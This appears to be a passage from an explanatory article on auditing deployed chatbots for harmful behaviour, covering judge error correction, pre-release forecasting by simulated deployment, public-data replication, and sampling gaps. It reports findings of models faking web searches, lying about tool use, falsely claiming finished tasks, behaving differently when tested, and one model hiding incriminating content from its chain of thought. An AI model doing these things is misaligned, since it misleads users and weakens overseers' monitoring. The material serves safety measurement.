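Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the judge labels 90% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful. The measured rate is then 0.09% + 0.0999%, or about 0.19%. This is nearly double the true rate, even though the judge is right about 999 of every 1,000 harmless conversations. Missing a tenth of the harmful conversations has a much smaller effect, because it lowers the estimate by only a tenth of the true rate.

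If the company knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges and credits to a 1978 paper. In the audit of 20,000 unflagged conversations, the judge would report about 34 cases, 14 real and 20 false. The measured rate is 0.172%, and the correction gives (0.172% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.08%, which is the true rate.

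The company has to estimate the error rates from conversations that people have labelled. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless conversations and find that the judge wrongly labelled 10 as harmful. The true f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. At the lower value the corrected rate is 0.14%, and at the upper value it is below zero, which is impossible. Dobi and colleagues show that harmless conversations matter most because, at a prevalence of 0.1%, the correction multiplies the variance in the estimate of f by almost 1 and the variance in the estimate of r by only one millionth. They therefore base the size of their validation sets on the number of harmless items.

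*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates, and a way to divide the labelling work that makes the interval as short as possible. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure but corrects it once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, and in the example f is more than half of the measured prevalence.

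Here too, the company can remove false positives with less work by having people recheck every conversation the judge marked harmful. They would read 34 conversations instead of 10,000 and discard the 20 that aren't harmful. The remaining 14 give a rate about a tenth too low, which the company can correct if it knows the judge's recall.

The labelled conversations must also resemble the audited ones. If the judge makes more mistakes on risky conversations, error rates measured on easy examples will be wrong, so Dobi and colleagues sample their validation conversations with the same probabilities they use for the audit.

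A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Applying the error rates from one model to both could produce a seemingly confident result that favors the worse model. These scores are far below what a judge would need for measuring rare harms, but a company comparing two models should still check the judge on each.

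### Forecasting a new model's rates

Auditors normally have to wait until people have used a model. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast an audit's results before release by simulating deployment. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each message, and had the new model write the next response. An AI judge then labelled the responses, and the share with a given problem was the forecast for that problem. After release, they checked the forecast by using the same judge on a random sample of real conversations.

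The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 series releases, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content and lying about tool use. They registered these forecasts before the release. Afterwards, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the results.

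OpenAI's usual method relies on "Challenging Prompts", real conversations chosen because they had caused misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the current set focuses on cases where existing models gave poor responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues compared Challenging Prompts with the simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

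Three of the six failures with Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe response to those prompts, so the method could not predict a change in either direction. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts were right 9 times. The simulation therefore did better only on large changes, although those matter most for release decisions.

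OpenAI chooses Challenging Prompts because an earlier model responded badly to them, and then tests how a new model responds to the same messages. Users, by contrast, flag the current model's own responses, and many of the conversations they flag turn out to be harmless. Users' propensity to report affects which conversations are flagged, but it need not affect which prompts OpenAI chooses. The comparison therefore shows a weakness of choosing conversations for their past failures, but it does not measure how well flagged conversations would predict a new model's behaviour.

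Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast rates more accurately than an even simpler method, which assumes that each rate stays the same as under the previous model. The results did not support this hypothesis, because the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, and a developer does not know in advance which rates will change. The simpler method also depends on a random audit of the old model, so its success is an argument for regular audits.

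The typical forecast for the GPT-5 series was off by a factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. For calculator hacking, in which the model fakes web searches, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. The real rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment, which removed any error from changes in what users asked, and compared the results with the real rates. They estimate that in a perfectly realistic environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Realism is harder for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. In a later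 test on coding tasks, an AI model imitated the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code, past tool calls and read-only network services, another model could barely tell the simulated work from real work.

Rates also changed while a model stayed in service, often by more than when a new model replaced it. Updates to OpenAI's instructions to its models may explain part of this. A company should therefore repeat its audits rather than rely on one from several months ago.

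Another advantage of using real conversations is that models often recognize purpose-written tests. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those in traditional evaluations. This can distort results in an unexpected direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved less safely in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially.

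### Repeating the simulation with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot sample a company's private traffic, but they can run the same simulation with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access to the models in return for agreeing to publication. Sheahan and Carroll randomly sampled about 100,000 conversations, had recent OpenAI models rewrite the last response in each, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic.

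In the three releases that Williams and colleagues analysed, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given problem 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the larger set of models that Sheahan and Carroll studied, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a company has halved its rate.

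WildChat's errors were much larger for problems connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six categories as for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, including these six, so a few extreme ratios may account for it. Another measure of error was also significantly higher for the agentic categories, so the finding that their errors were larger is more reliable than the figure of 37.

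The age and brevity of the conversations probably contribute to this weakness. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. People who knew their chats would be published may also have avoided sensitive subjects. Few of the conversations resemble a task in which a model works for an hour with many tools.

Outsiders can still use the same public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and an OpenAI model judged whether each response was misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The agreement may also reflect common faults that both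 methods detect, and it provides little evidence about rare, severe harm.

### Harm that the judge misses

Random sampling ensures that harmful conversations enter the audit, but the judge still has to recognize them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used automatically generated test conversations to study an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100, the automated quality check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot repair such a result, because a check that never reports a failure gives the same output whether defects are rare or common.

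The AI judge had recorded many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults with the cart or order confirmation, and the judge scored 113 of those conversations under "brand voice" because its rubric had no suitable category. The final check did not use the scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A company should therefore have people read some conversations that passed, and test the whole process that produces the published rate.

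Some misbehaviour is visible only in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which outsiders usually cannot see. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the chain of thought from the judge, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

A judge that reads the chain of thought may also miss more harm as models change. The GPT-6 Astra system card states that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's. Half as many flags would then mean that Astra misbehaved two-thirds as often as Sol.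 A company should therefore measure the judge's recall again for each new model before it treats fewer flags as an improvement.

### Conversations that the sample leaves out

A random sample represents only the conversations that could have been selected. Williams and colleagues excluded some groups, such as business customers and people who do not share their data, and weighting cannot make the sample represent them.

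Suppose an audit excludes 30% of a service's traffic and finds a prevalence of 0.1% in the rest. If the excluded conversations are harmful twice as often, the overall prevalence is 0.13%. If they are harmful ten times as often, it is 0.37%. The audit data alone are not enough to determine which is true. The company might be able to review flagged conversations from the excluded groups and multiply the audited rate by an odds ratio, but the result would again depend on assumptions about reporting. It is simpler to publish the rate for the audited traffic and state how much was excluded.

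Privacy is a good reason for some of these exclusions. Unlike people who file a report, people whose conversations are randomly sampled have not asked anyone to look at them. OpenAI automatically removed names and other identifying information before the analysis and published only totals. With an AI judge, people read fewer private conversations, but they still have to read some to measure the judge's errors.

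Risk-weighted sampling lets a company reach a given precision with fewer conversations, though a larger share of those it reads will be sensitive. Pinterest uses the labels from its sample only to measure prevalence, never to act against a user or a post. A chat company could adopt the same rule so that a random audit would not put anyone's account at risk.
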